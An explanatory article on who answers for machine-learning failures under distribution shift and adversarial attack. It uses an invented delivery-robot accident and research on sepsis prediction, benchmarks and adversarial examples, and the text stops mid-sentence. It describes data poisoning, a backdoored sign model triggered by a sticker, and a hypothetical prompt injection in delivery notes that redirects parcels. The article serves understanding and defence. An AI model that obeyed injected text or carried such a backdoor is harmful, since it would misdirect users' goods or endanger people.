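# Who is responsible when machine learning fails under distribution shift or adversarial attack

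## What do distribution shift, adversarial attack and responsibility mean?

In machine learning, a computer derives a rule from examples, whereas older software follows rules that a programmer wrote by hand. Machine learning systems often do well in tests and then fail in use. One cause is distribution shift, which means that conditions have changed since the developer gathered the examples. Another is an adversarial attack, in which someone tampers with the system's inputs or the examples it learns from. When such a failure injures a person, somebody has to work out who should answer for it and who should pay.

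In an invented case, a developer builds a small delivery robot that travels along pavements at walking pace and navigates with cameras and a learned model. A courier firm buys a fleet of these robots to use in a city and employs a remote attendant, who watches several of them on a screen and can stop any one. A robot drives onto a crossing where it should have waited and knocks down a pedestrian, who breaks a wrist. In one version, the first snow of the winter has hidden the road markings, and the developer's training pictures showed almost nothing but clear streets. In the other, the streets are dry, but somebody has put stickers on a sign and the model mistakes it for a different one.

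Real disputes already look much like this. A parking attendant in Arizona has sued the delivery robot maker Starship Technologies, alleging that one of its robots knocked her to the ground at a university garage in 2023, according to KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026). Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026) reports that a robot in Tallinn entered a crossing against a red light in October 2026, and a bus driver braked so sharply that standing passengers fell.

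### Training data, test data and three kinds of shift

Before release, the developer uses most of the collected examples as training data, from which the computer derives the model, and holds back the rest as test data to estimate how often the finished model will err. The estimate is based on the assumption that later inputs will resemble the collected examples. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, describe how developers often assume that training, test and run-time data all come from one distribution, meaning one overall pattern of which inputs occur and how often. This is usually called the closed-world assumption.

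Testing a model on data from the same source as its training data cannot show how well it will handle distribution shift. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes a company that trained a roadside detector for self-driving cars partly on images from a game engine. The detector did very well on test images from the same engine but disastrously in a real car, because the engine had drawn every roadside with the same texture.

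Distribution shift, then, is any difference between the data a developer trained a system on and the data it meets in use. To sort the differences, write $X$ for the input and $Y$ for the correct answer. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) starts from the fact that the joint probability of the two factors in two ways:

$$P(X,Y) = P(Y \mid X)\,P(X) = P(X \mid Y)\,P(Y)$$

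$P(Y \mid X)$ is the probability of an answer given an input. Each kind of shift changes one factor in a pair and leaves the other fixed.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs $P(X)$ changes, but the right answer for any given input does not. Snow, for example, changes how pictures of a crossing look but not where the crossing is. Under label shift, the distribution of answers $P(Y)$ changes, but each answer still goes with the same sort of input. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) mentions a pandemic, during which a patient with given symptoms becomes more likely to have the disease, even though the disease produces the same symptoms as before. Under concept drift, $P(Y \mid X)$ changes, so the same input calls for a different answer. The same survey gives the example of a patchy pattern in chest X-rays that doctors might have labelled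 bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards.

*Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) notes that researchers who study data streams commonly call every kind of change "concept drift". The narrow sense is worth keeping in discussions of responsibility, because pure concept drift can make a sound model wrong without any visible change in its inputs. In an extreme example from *Dive into Deep Learning*, all cats become dogs overnight but the pictures stay the same, so nothing in the pictures reveals the change. No developer can therefore promise that a model will withstand distribution shift in general, and any promise has to name the changes it covers.

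Engineers make that promise by stating operating conditions, which are the places, inputs and uses for which they designed and tested the system. Hodge and colleagues use a traffic-sign detector to show how failures relate to these conditions. A Chinese sign is outside the operating conditions of a car for the European market. A rare European sign is within them, but the training images may include too few examples for the model to learn it. The developer's training choices can also make a model fail on a sign that the data covered adequately. These are different failings, and different people may be responsible for them. If the courier firm's city has snow every winter and the developer sold the robot for that city, snow is one of the operating conditions and the gap is in the developer's data. If the developer's manual rules out snow, the question is whether the person who sent the robot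 out that morning is responsible.

### Attacks and threat models

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong. The stickers on the sign are one example. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) describes a medical one, in which noise added to an X-ray changes the model's reading from normal to abnormal.

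In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training data, which makes the resulting model misbehave. In an experiment that Siva Kumar and colleagues cite, researchers added malicious records to a dataset for predicting doses of the blood thinner warfarin. Adding them at a rate of 8% changed the recommended dose by about 75% for half of the patients.

In prompt injection, an attacker places text in material that a language model will read, and the model follows that text as an instruction. This can happen because the model takes in instructions and ordinary material as one stream of text. If the courier firm let a language model read customers' delivery notes and choose where to leave each parcel, a carefully worded note could redirect other people's parcels to the address of the customer who wrote it.

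No system withstands every attacker, so security engineers begin with a threat model, a statement of what an attacker is assumed to know, want and be able to change. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The attacker may want to disable the system, corrupt its output, extract private information or, with generative systems, put it to forbidden uses. Capabilities range from typing a query to altering the training data. The attacker may know the model's inner workings or only its visible behaviour. In the sticker example, the attacker wants a wrong output, can touch a public sign but not the robot, and may know nothing about the model. Writing this down commits the developer to a view of which attacks the robot should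 withstand, much as stating operating conditions commits the developer to a view of which weather it should handle.

The sticker attacker also doesn't break into the system, but only gives it an input, as anyone may. Siva Kumar and colleagues list eleven kinds of attack, and seven of them, including altered inputs and poisoned data, violate no traditional notion of access or authorisation. These attacks therefore don't fit the usual idea of hacking well.

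A witness who sees a sticker on a sign also can't tell which attack took place, because the sticker could be fooling an untampered model or triggering a backdoor, a flaw hidden in the model during training. Researchers have built a street-sign model with a backdoor that made it read stop signs as speed limits only when a special sticker was present. If the robot's vision model came from a supplier and contained such a flaw, the decisive tampering happened during the supplier's training, perhaps years before anyone touched the sign.

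### Intentional and unintentional failures

Siva Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft and Harvard proposed their 2019 list of machine learning failures partly to give engineers, lawyers and policymakers a common vocabulary. The list separates intentional failures, in which an active adversary tries to subvert the system, from unintentional ones, in which the system produces an outcome that is "formally correct but completely unsafe". Intentional failures include poisoning and altered inputs, and unintentional ones include distribution shift and incomplete testing. The NIST taxonomy draws the same distinction and leaves out design flaws that cause failures without an adversary.

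The division is useful because it separates cases that have a wrongdoer from cases that may have none. But it depends on someone's intent, which makes it unreliable when that person is unknown. If the stickers on the sign were put there to advertise a band, nobody meant to fool a robot, so by definition the sign is a case of shift rather than an adversarial example. Yet the camera receives the same image, and the fall breaks the same wrist. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* itself relays the point that wind knocking down a stop sign is a more realistic worry than an attacker perturbing the model.

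The Tallinn collision is hard to classify as either distribution shift or an adversarial attack. The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing* reports that Starship attributed the robot's misreading of the traffic light to night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the alignment of the pedestrian and vehicle signals. Someone put up the advertisement deliberately, but presumably not to mislead robots.

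The line between distribution shift and adversarial attack blurs further when people respond to the model itself. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the example of a lender whose model has found that borrowers in Oxford shoes repay and borrowers in trainers default. Once the lender acts on this pattern, all the applicants start wearing Oxfords, and the shoes no longer predict repayment. Researchers distinguish gaming, which changes the model's prediction but not the fact it predicts, from improvement, which changes the fact, as *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) explains. An applicant who buys Oxfords is gaming, while one who pays off debts is improving. The applicant who buys Oxfords is deliberately changing an input to get a different output, which is most of what defines an adversarial example, even though neither applicant resembles a person who sabotages a road sign.

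A deployed model can change the data it encounters even when nobody acts strategically. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of models that change what they predict, give the example of a navigation app. It finds the fastest route, many drivers take it, and the route clogs. They write $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that appears once someone deploys a model with parameters $\theta$. This description fits the drivers, the borrowers and, as Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, adversarial attacks.

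So the mathematics alone will not distinguish an attack from an adaptation. The difference is whether the person did something wrong, which is a moral or legal judgement. For responsibility, it may matter more that the model's release prompted the change. A developer or deployer can less easily blame bad luck for a shift that their own product prompted than for one caused by a freak snowfall.

### The parties and the senses of "responsible"

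Six parties recur in cases like the robot's. The developer trains the model or builds the system. A component supplier provides part of it, such as a camera or a ready-made vision model. The deployer, here the courier firm, uses the system in its own operations. The user, here the attendant, operates the system or relies on its output. The victim, here the pedestrian, is the only lawful party who never agreed to have anything to do with the robot. The sticker version also involves an attacker.

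One firm can hold several of these roles. Starship makes its robots and also operated the one in the Tallinn collision. The Machine Record describes that robot as a Bolt delivery robot, so Bolt's name was attached to it too. A courier firm that retrains the model on data from its own streets takes on part of the developer's role. With so many contributors, it can be hard to tell whose work caused a given harm, which is known as the problem of many hands.

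Calling one of these parties "responsible" can mean at least four different things. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) can be used to distinguish them.

In its least demanding sense, responsibility means causing harm. The robot caused the injury, and in a sense so did the snow. Cooper and colleagues, who include the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, repeat her comparison of blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting. The bullet helps cause the harm but has no intentions.

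Cooper and colleagues, following the philosopher Joel Feinberg, hold that people are blameworthy only if they caused the harm and were at fault. The fault may lie with the developer who never tested the robot in snow, with the courier firm that ignored a warning, or with nobody. Engineers can also use a system's known error rate as an excuse. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer detector that is 94% accurate, as its engineers said it would be, so the engineers can dismiss each missed tumour as expected error. They reply that the margin of error results from human decisions. The robot's developer has even less of an excuse, because an error rate measured on clear streets is a poor guide to the error rate on snowy ones.

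Being answerable means owing someone an explanation. Cooper and colleagues draw on the political scientist Mark Bovens, who holds that an accountable party has an enforceable obligation to explain and justify itself to a forum, such as a court, a regulator or the public, and may face sanctions. A party that is to blame is usually answerable too, but a party can be answerable without being to blame because it holds the records or ran the operation. The courier firm would have to explain where its robot was and what the attendant saw, even if the firm did nothing wrong.

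Being liable means having to compensate the victim. Liability often follows blame, but the law can separate them. In the sticker version, the attacker is clearly to blame but may never be found, while the developer might have to pay despite having been careful. Much disagreement about AI accidents comes from switching between these senses of responsibility, as when a company shows that it was not to blame and concludes that it should not pay.

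Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care, so the pedestrian would have to show what a careful developer or courier firm would have done differently. Strict liability doesn't require proof of carelessness, but the victim must still show that the product or activity caused the harm and, in most product cases, that the product was defective. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or the public is entitled to expect.

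Comparative fault divides a loss by each party's percentage of fault, including the victim's own. If the pedestrian's loss is €50,000 and a court puts 60% of the fault on the developer, 30% on the courier firm and 10% on the pedestrian, who was looking at a phone, the pedestrian can recover €45,000. Joint and several liability lets the pedestrian collect the full €45,000 from either firm. If the courier firm pays it all, it can seek €30,000 from the developer, but it bears the shortfall if the developer is bankrupt. In that case, without joint and several liability, the pedestrian would get only €15,000, from the courier firm.

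## Why do learned systems fail when conditions differ from their training data?

Training a model means searching for the rule with the smallest average error on the training examples. Write $P$ for the distribution those examples come from and $\ell$ for the penalty on a wrong answer. The developer looks for a model $f$ that keeps

$$\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(X),Y)\big]$$

small, and the test on held-back data estimates the same quantity. No other distribution appears anywhere in the procedure. A model can therefore have an excellent average on $P$ and behave in any way at all on inputs that $P$ rarely or never produces.

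Averaging also hides rare conditions that the data does include. Suppose one in a thousand of the robot developer's pictures shows snow, and the model misreads 1% of the dry crossings and every snowy one. Its overall error is about 1.1%, compared with 1.0% for a model that handles snow as well as dry streets. A developer could easily overlook so small a difference, even though the first model misreads every crossing when it snows.

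### A ceiling on error in a new setting

Learning theory does limit how much worse a model can get, provided someone can say how the new setting differs from the old one. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider models that answer yes or no. A source domain $S$ supplies the training data, and the model will work in a target domain $T$. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the class of models the developer could have chosen from. For every model $h$ in that class, and leaving aside a correction for finite samples,

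$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(D_S, D_T) + \lambda$$

The left side is the error rate in the new setting. The first term on the right, $\varepsilon_S(h)$, is the error rate in the old setting, which an ordinary test estimates.

The middle term measures how much the source and target inputs differ in ways this class of models can detect. Any two models in the class disagree on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs. Half of $d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ is the largest difference between those two fractions across all pairs of models. If two models agree on every picture of a dry street but disagree on half of the snowy ones, at least one of them is often wrong in snow, and the dry pictures can't show which.

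The last term, $\lambda$, is the combined error in both settings of the single model that does best across the two. When $\lambda$ is large, no model in the class works well in both settings, so training on source data alone can't be expected to produce a good model for the target. The overnight swap of cats and dogs is the extreme case. The pictures stay the same, so the middle term is zero, but a model that labels a picture correctly before the swap labels it incorrectly afterwards, and $\lambda$ equals 1. With snow, one good model could handle both dry and snowy streets, so $\lambda$ is small and the problem comes from the middle term.

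The proof compares $h$ with that best joint model, $h^*$. The target error of $h$ is at most the target error of $h^*$ plus the rate at which the two models disagree on target inputs. That rate exceeds their disagreement rate on source inputs by at most half the divergence, and their disagreement rate on source inputs is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

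With a source error of 2%, a middle term of 30 points and a $\lambda$ of 4%, the target error cannot exceed 36%, though it might still be 2%. For very flexible models, which can disagree in almost any way, this upper limit is often too high to be useful.

The formula still shows what a careful developer could check. The developer can estimate the middle term without correct answers from the new setting, by training a second model to tell training pictures from pictures from the new city. The more easily it does so, the larger the divergence. Estimating $\lambda$ does require those answers, and *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) points out that even a divergence of zero may not be enough for a model to carry over. So the robot's developer could find out that January looks different without labelling any pictures, but would have to label some January pictures to learn whether the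 robot still works.

### When only the proportions change

Under label shift, a model can become much less useful without getting worse at its task. For example, a medical test might flag 80% of ill patients (its sensitivity) and clear 90% of healthy ones (its specificity). Among 1,000 patients at a specialist clinic where 20% are ill, the test flags 160 of the 200 ill patients and 80 of the 800 healthy ones, so 160 of its 240 alarms, or 67%, are correct.

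Now a hospital uses the same test on a general population in which 2% are ill. Among 1,000 patients the test flags 16 of the 20 ill people and 98 of the 980 healthy ones. Only 16 of 114 alarms are correct, or 14%. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of patients who are ill,

$$P(\text{ill} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.8\,\pi}{0.8\,\pi + 0.1\,(1-\pi)}$$

The developer's stated sensitivity and specificity remain true throughout. But a nurse who learned in the clinic to trust the alarm would now be wrong about six times in seven because of the local rate of illness, which the hospital is better placed to know than the developer.

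### Shortcuts and models with equal scores

Changes in the inputs do the most damage when a model has learned a rule based on features that only happened to go with the right answer. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) calls such rules shortcuts. They do well on standard tests but fail under harder conditions. In a toy demonstration, a network learned to tell stars from moons using pictures in which the stars were always in the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on similar pictures but no better than guessing once the shapes moved, because it had learned to use position, which predicted the answer as well as shape did in the training data.

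Geirhos and colleagues also describe a model that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined this with the hospital's pneumonia rate to make fairly good predictions while learning little about pneumonia. In the snow version of the robot's accident, the model may have learned to find crossings by their white stripes, ignoring the kerb and the signal post.

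D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that developers often can't use test scores to pick the model with fewer shortcuts. They call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that score equally well on ordinary test data. Arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that set the model's starting point, then determine which one the developer gets.

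Researchers trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier, ResNet-50, on the same photographs, changing only the random seed. Average accuracy on ordinary test photographs was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. They then tested the copies on artificially degraded photographs. Under heavy pixelation, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the degraded ones.

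D'Amour and colleagues also used ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. Pairs of copies disagreed on 51% of these photographs, compared with 25% of ordinary test photographs from the same categories. The middle term of the bound measures this kind of gap in disagreement.

Underspecification differs from a case in which the training data rewards the wrong rule. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-lesion model that relied on surgical ink, because doctors had marked the lesions they thought were cancerous. The ink reflected the doctors' judgement, so any model that made the best use of the training data had to use it, and retraining with a new seed would not have helped. An underspecified procedure may produce a sound model, but the ordinary test cannot distinguish it from the others. A developer who cites that test as proof of care has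 shown only that the robot's model is one of a group that would pass it, some of which may be much worse in snow than others. Distinguishing between them requires tests that target the conditions in question.

### Why the failure may give no warning

Most classifiers report a confidence with each answer, but it does not necessarily fall when the input is unfamiliar. A simple two-way classifier combines the evidence into a score $s$ and reports $1/(1+e^{-s})$ as the probability of "yes", so a score of 2 gives 88% and a score of 6 gives 99.8%. The score depends on how far the input lies from the boundary between the two answers, and the formula has no term for whether the training data contained anything similar. An unfamiliar picture can therefore get a high score if it strongly triggers a shortcut the model has learned.

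A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Developers can check this, but they normally do so on data similar to the training data. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a model to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the random starting point. Two of these versions were almost identically calibrated on images from four camera types used in training, but their calibration differed markedly on images from a fifth type that was not used in training.

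Confidence has some value as a signal. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) cites early work showing that unfamiliar inputs tend to get lower top confidence than familiar ones. But this is a tendency across many inputs, and a single dangerous input can still get high confidence. In that case the robot has no internal signal to stop, and an attendant who watches several screens and relies on the robots to flag low confidence will not notice in time.

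### WILDS and the Epic sepsis model

By 2020 researchers had many artificial examples of shift, such as recoloured digits, but fewer measurements from real applications. For *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled ten datasets with shifts that users would meet in practice, and trained standard models of the time on each. The table gives five of the results.

| Task | What changes | Measure | Familiar conditions | Changed conditions |
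|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tumours in tissue slides | New hospital | Accuracy | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| Naming animals in camera-trap photographs | New cameras | Score averaged over species | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Flagging toxic comments | Worst-served demographic group instead of the average | Accuracy | 92.2% | 56.0% |
| Classifying land use from satellites | Later years, worst region | Accuracy | 48.6% | 32.3% |
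| Completing computer code | New code repositories | Accuracy on the main type of query | 75.4% | 67.9% |

A lower score in a new place might only mean that the place is harder. Where Koh and colleagues had enough data, they checked this by training a second model on a mixture that included the new conditions and testing both models on the same new data. The satellite figures come from such a comparison. The second model scored 48.6% and the first scored 32.3% on the same pictures, so the difficulty of the pictures was not the main obstacle.

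They also tried three training methods meant to cope with shift. Two encourage a model to use features that work the same way across hospitals or cameras. The third concentrates on the group with the worst results, and it raised accuracy on the group of comments where accuracy was lowest from 56% to 70%. On the other datasets the methods generally did no better than ordinary training, and one of them cut accuracy on the tumour slides from 70.3% to 59.5%.

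These numbers are a poor guide to how often shift does harm, because Koh and colleagues chose the datasets for their large drops. They also list real changes that caused no drop or only a modest one, including new locations for object recognition in self-driving cars and many changes over time in product reviews. In data on police stops in New York, accuracy differed widely between racial groups, but training a model on the worst-served groups didn't help. The cause was probably noisier data, not shift. An injured person can therefore show that a model did badly in a new place without showing why.

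The best-documented failure in actual use involves a model that predicts sepsis, a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it to score each patient's risk. Here Epic is the developer, the hospitals are deployers and the clinicians are users. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reports a test of the model by University of Michigan researchers on 38,455 hospital stays. They measured the area under the curve, which is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without, and is 0.5 for guessing. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63.

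The Epic Sepsis Model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, which adds that Epic disputed the study. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that the model's alarms were correct 12% of the time.

Shift accounts for only part of that gap. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, told the university that Epic had used a different definition of sepsis and that its analysis wasn't wrong. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset from the moment a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The researchers used clinical criteria and discarded alerts that came after a clinician had acted. The model also used antibiotics as an input. An order for antibiotics often means that a doctor already suspects an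 infection, so, like the surgical ink, it predicts the recorded diagnosis well but helps little with a patient whose sepsis nobody has noticed yet.

Later studies confirmed the weakness and showed how much it varied between hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled results from more than 920,000 patients or stays and found an overall score of 0.65, with chance explaining almost none of the variation between sites. The same review found that Epic's model for predicting readmission performed nearly as well in external tests as Epic had reported, scoring 0.70 rather than 0.73. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, scores in individual tests of the first sepsis model ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

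In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which uses a clinical definition of sepsis and can be trained on each hospital's own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed the new version through 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems. It scored between 0.82 and 0.92, while the first version, running silently on the same patients, scored between 0.65 and 0.84. All four health systems had trained the new version locally before switching it on, so the study can't separate the benefit of local data from that of a better design.

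Large differences between sites remained. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one hospital would have had to set the alarm at a score of 14 and another at 37. At those settings, between 13% and 26% of alarms were correct. Because sepsis is rare, label shift explains most of these low percentages, but it doesn't explain the ranking of the hospitals. Alarms were correct less often at Michigan (13%) than at MetroHealth in Cleveland (20%), even though sepsis was more than twice as common among the Michigan patients studied (4.1% against 1.8%), which by itself would make alarms more reliable. The model correctly cleared only 83% of patients without sepsis at Michigan, compared with 96% at MetroHealth. Wong and colleagues suggest that specialist centres such as Michigan's treat more complicated patients. A hospital that corrected only for its sepsis rate would have misjudged the tool, because the patients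 themselves also differed.

Wong and colleagues conclude that each hospital should test the model on its own patients. As of August 2025, four years after the Michigan results, Epic counted more than 100 organisations still using the first version.

### Language models and agents

A language model's inputs shift as people change what they ask of it. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, drew on a million queries that people had sent to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024. They trained small open models on prompts from one period, group of users or place and tested them on prompts from another. They compared each model with an "oracle", the same base model trained on data from the test setting. A larger model, GPT-4o, judged which answer was better. Over 192 settings, the models tested on shifted prompts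 lost 73% of the comparisons on average.

That 73% is the share of comparisons lost, not a fall in quality, and it combines very different results. Where only time had passed, the older model lost 44% of comparisons and won 37%, a modest disadvantage. Where the users or the place had changed, it lost about 88% and won 1% or 2%. These two sets of results aren't quite comparable, because in the tests over time the oracle's training period included the older model's, which narrows the difference between the two models.

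Larger shifts of the same kind tended to go with larger losses. As the gap between the training months and the test month grew, the prompts became less alike and the older models lost more often. But the size of a shift did not reliably predict which kind of change would do more harm. On a scale where 1 means that two bodies of text are alike, prompts from different user groups scored 0.61 and prompts from different months scored 0.54, yet changing groups did far more harm. One possible reason is that heavy users reuse the same template, so an oracle trained on their prompts has near-copies of the test prompts in its training data. A deployer who monitors only how much the inputs have changed could underestimate the effect of a new group of users.

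The evidence is more mixed for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The tasks came from two benchmarks, one of 165 general research problems and one of 26 airline customer-service cases. They ran each task five times unchanged and reworded it in five ways. They also made tools fail at random with a probability of 20%, and changed the names and formats of the data the tools returned. They measured robustness as accuracy under each disturbance divided by accuracy without it.

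Most models handled broken tools and changed formats almost perfectly. Rewording the request, for example from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan", caused more trouble, though how much varied widely between models. The newest models were modestly better at handling rewording. Rabanser and colleagues found that overall reliability improved only slightly over the 24 months of releases, while accuracy rose much more.

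Rabanser and colleagues also looked at whether an agent can predict its own failures. Calibration has improved noticeably, but an agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and reports 70% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, and its user still can't tell which tasks to check. The user needs confidence to be higher on the successes than on the failures. By this measure, recent models had improved on the customer-service cases but not on the general research problems, where some of the newest did worse than their predecessors. These results come from two benchmarks, one with only 26 tasks, which is a narrow basis for conclusions about agents in general. The researchers also acknowledge that they tested only some of the changes that agents meet in practice.

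### Has scale reduced the problem?

There is good evidence that training on very large datasets helps models cope with changed conditions, which partly supports the hope that a model trained on nearly everything will encounter little that is new to it. Alongside the 50 ordinary classifiers, D'Amour and colleagues tested a larger one that had first been trained on about 300 million images. It scored 52.0% on the unusual photographs of ObjectNet, compared with 25.9% for the ordinary classifiers, and 55.5% under heavy pixelation, compared with 19.7%. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) also accepts that training on very large datasets has generally made language models more robust than earlier designs. The agents' tolerance of broken tools is consistent with this.

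The larger classifier was still underspecified. Thirty copies scored nearly the same on the ordinary test, but their scores on ObjectNet were spread about five times as widely. Geirhos and colleagues argued in 2020 that multiplying the size of a dataset doesn't remove shortcuts, because systematic patterns, such as cows standing on grass, remain.

Recent work on programs that detect AI-written text gives some support to that view. A detector must cope with topics and text generators that its developer never saw. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) reports that combining several training collections helped, but that detectors still performed far worse on a collection left out of training than on familiar ones. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports that language models still have trouble with very long inputs and conversations of many turns, and that small classifiers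 used to monitor a model through its internal state struggled with the same inputs.

Seegmiller and Preum's results are weaker evidence against the benefits of scale than they may seem. Their 14-billion-parameter model lost about as often as the 7-billion-parameter version, but each was compared with an oracle of its own size, so the larger model may well have given better answers in absolute terms. Both were also far smaller than the leading models of 2026.

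On balance, scale seems to have made many known shifts less damaging, but developers still don't know which shifts remain harmful, and scale may make those harder to identify. The robot's developer can look through the training pictures and see that they contain almost no snow. Nobody can check the text of the internet this way, and *At the Edge of Understanding* notes that such large and mixed datasets make it hard to see where a model's abilities end.

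### What could a developer have foreseen?

Some distribution shift is almost certain after a system is deployed. Hospitals buy new scanners, customers find new uses for a product, and winter arrives every year. A developer can also name many of the likely changes in advance. Snow is among the most obvious for a robot sold to a northern city.

The effect of an identified change is harder to predict, especially when several changes occur together. In Koh and colleagues' satellite data, accuracy differed between regions only when the images also came from later years. A developer who compared the regions using images from the training years would have found no such difference. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025), a study of the robustness requirement in the EU's AI Act, concludes that the relevant disturbances cannot be defined unambiguously, because the place of use can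 introduce uncertainties that are difficult to anticipate or quantify.

In the case of the Tallinn traffic light, hardly any developer would have listed "illuminated advertisement at night, near two signals at an awkward angle" as a test condition. But any developer of such a robot could have predicted that it would sometimes misread a light, and that it might do so with full confidence. So even if nobody could have foreseen the advertisement, the developer should expect to be asked what other safeguard would have kept the robot off the crossing.

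## Why can an attacker make an accurate system fail?

The developer's test estimates the average error over inputs that arrive in the ordinary way, but an attacker picks the input. If $\Delta$ is the set of changes the attacker can make, the error that matters is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\,\ell(f(X+\delta),Y)\Big]$$

Ordinary training minimises the same expression without the maximum. Including the maximum means measuring the error on each input after the most harmful change available. A model can have an average error near zero and a worst-case error near 100% if almost every picture it gets right has a close neighbour that it gets wrong. Ordinary testing won't reveal this, because those neighbours hardly ever turn up by chance.

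In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) tested a simple classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of ordinary images. They then made each pixel lighter or darker, whichever harmed the classifier more, by a quarter of the range from black to white. People can still read digits altered by that much, but the classifier got 99% of them wrong.

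Worst-case error depends on what $\Delta$ contains, which is part of the threat model. The same model might withstand a faint change to every pixel but fail when somebody covers a tenth of the sign.

### Many small changes in the same direction

Goodfellow and colleagues explained the failure with a short piece of algebra. Take a model that multiplies each of $n$ inputs, such as the brightness of a pixel, by a weight and adds up the results:

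$$s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n$$

Suppose the attacker may change each input by at most $c$. To raise the score as far as possible, the attacker raises every input that has a positive weight and lowers every input that has a negative one. Each change then adds $c|w_i|$. If the weights have an average size of $m$, the score rises by

$$c\,\big(|w_1|+|w_2|+\dots+|w_n|\big) = c\,m\,n$$

With 10,000 inputs, weights of 0.01 and changes of 0.01, the score moves by $0.01 \times 0.01 \times 10{,}000 = 1$. Few people would notice a change of 0.01 in a pixel's brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. But moving the score from −0.5 to 0.5 raises the classifier's confidence in "yes" from 38% to 62%, which reverses its answer. For the same permitted change to each pixel, the effect on the score grows with the number of pixels.

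Random noise of the same size has far less effect. If each input moves up or down by 0.01 at random, the changes mostly cancel. Their average effect is zero, and when all the weights are the same size, the typical effect is $c\,m\sqrt{n} = 0.01$, a hundredth of the attacker's. A developer who tests the robot on grainy pictures therefore learns little about attacks. Training on such noise barely helps either. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on a network that classified handwritten digits, the network still misclassified between 86% and 90% of their adversarial examples, about as many as before.

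Engineers build most neural networks from many parts that each behave almost like a weighted sum, because these are easier to train. The attacker calculates how quickly the error grows as each pixel changes, then shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the error. This one-step attack made the digit-reading network misread 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its answers.

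For deep networks, the linear account is at best an approximation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the path from an ordinary picture to an adversarial one crosses many linear pieces of the network, usually more than a path in a random direction does. This contradicts the assumption that the network is linear around each input, though the attack still works. The linear account also doesn't explain why training would give weight to thousands of faint patterns.

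### Features that predict well but break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, answer that those patterns help the model get ordinary pictures right. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, and write the correct answer $y$ as $+1$ or $-1$. A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the answer, so that $\mathbb{E}[y\,f(x)]$ is above zero. It is robustly useful if it still tends to agree after the attacker's worst permitted change:

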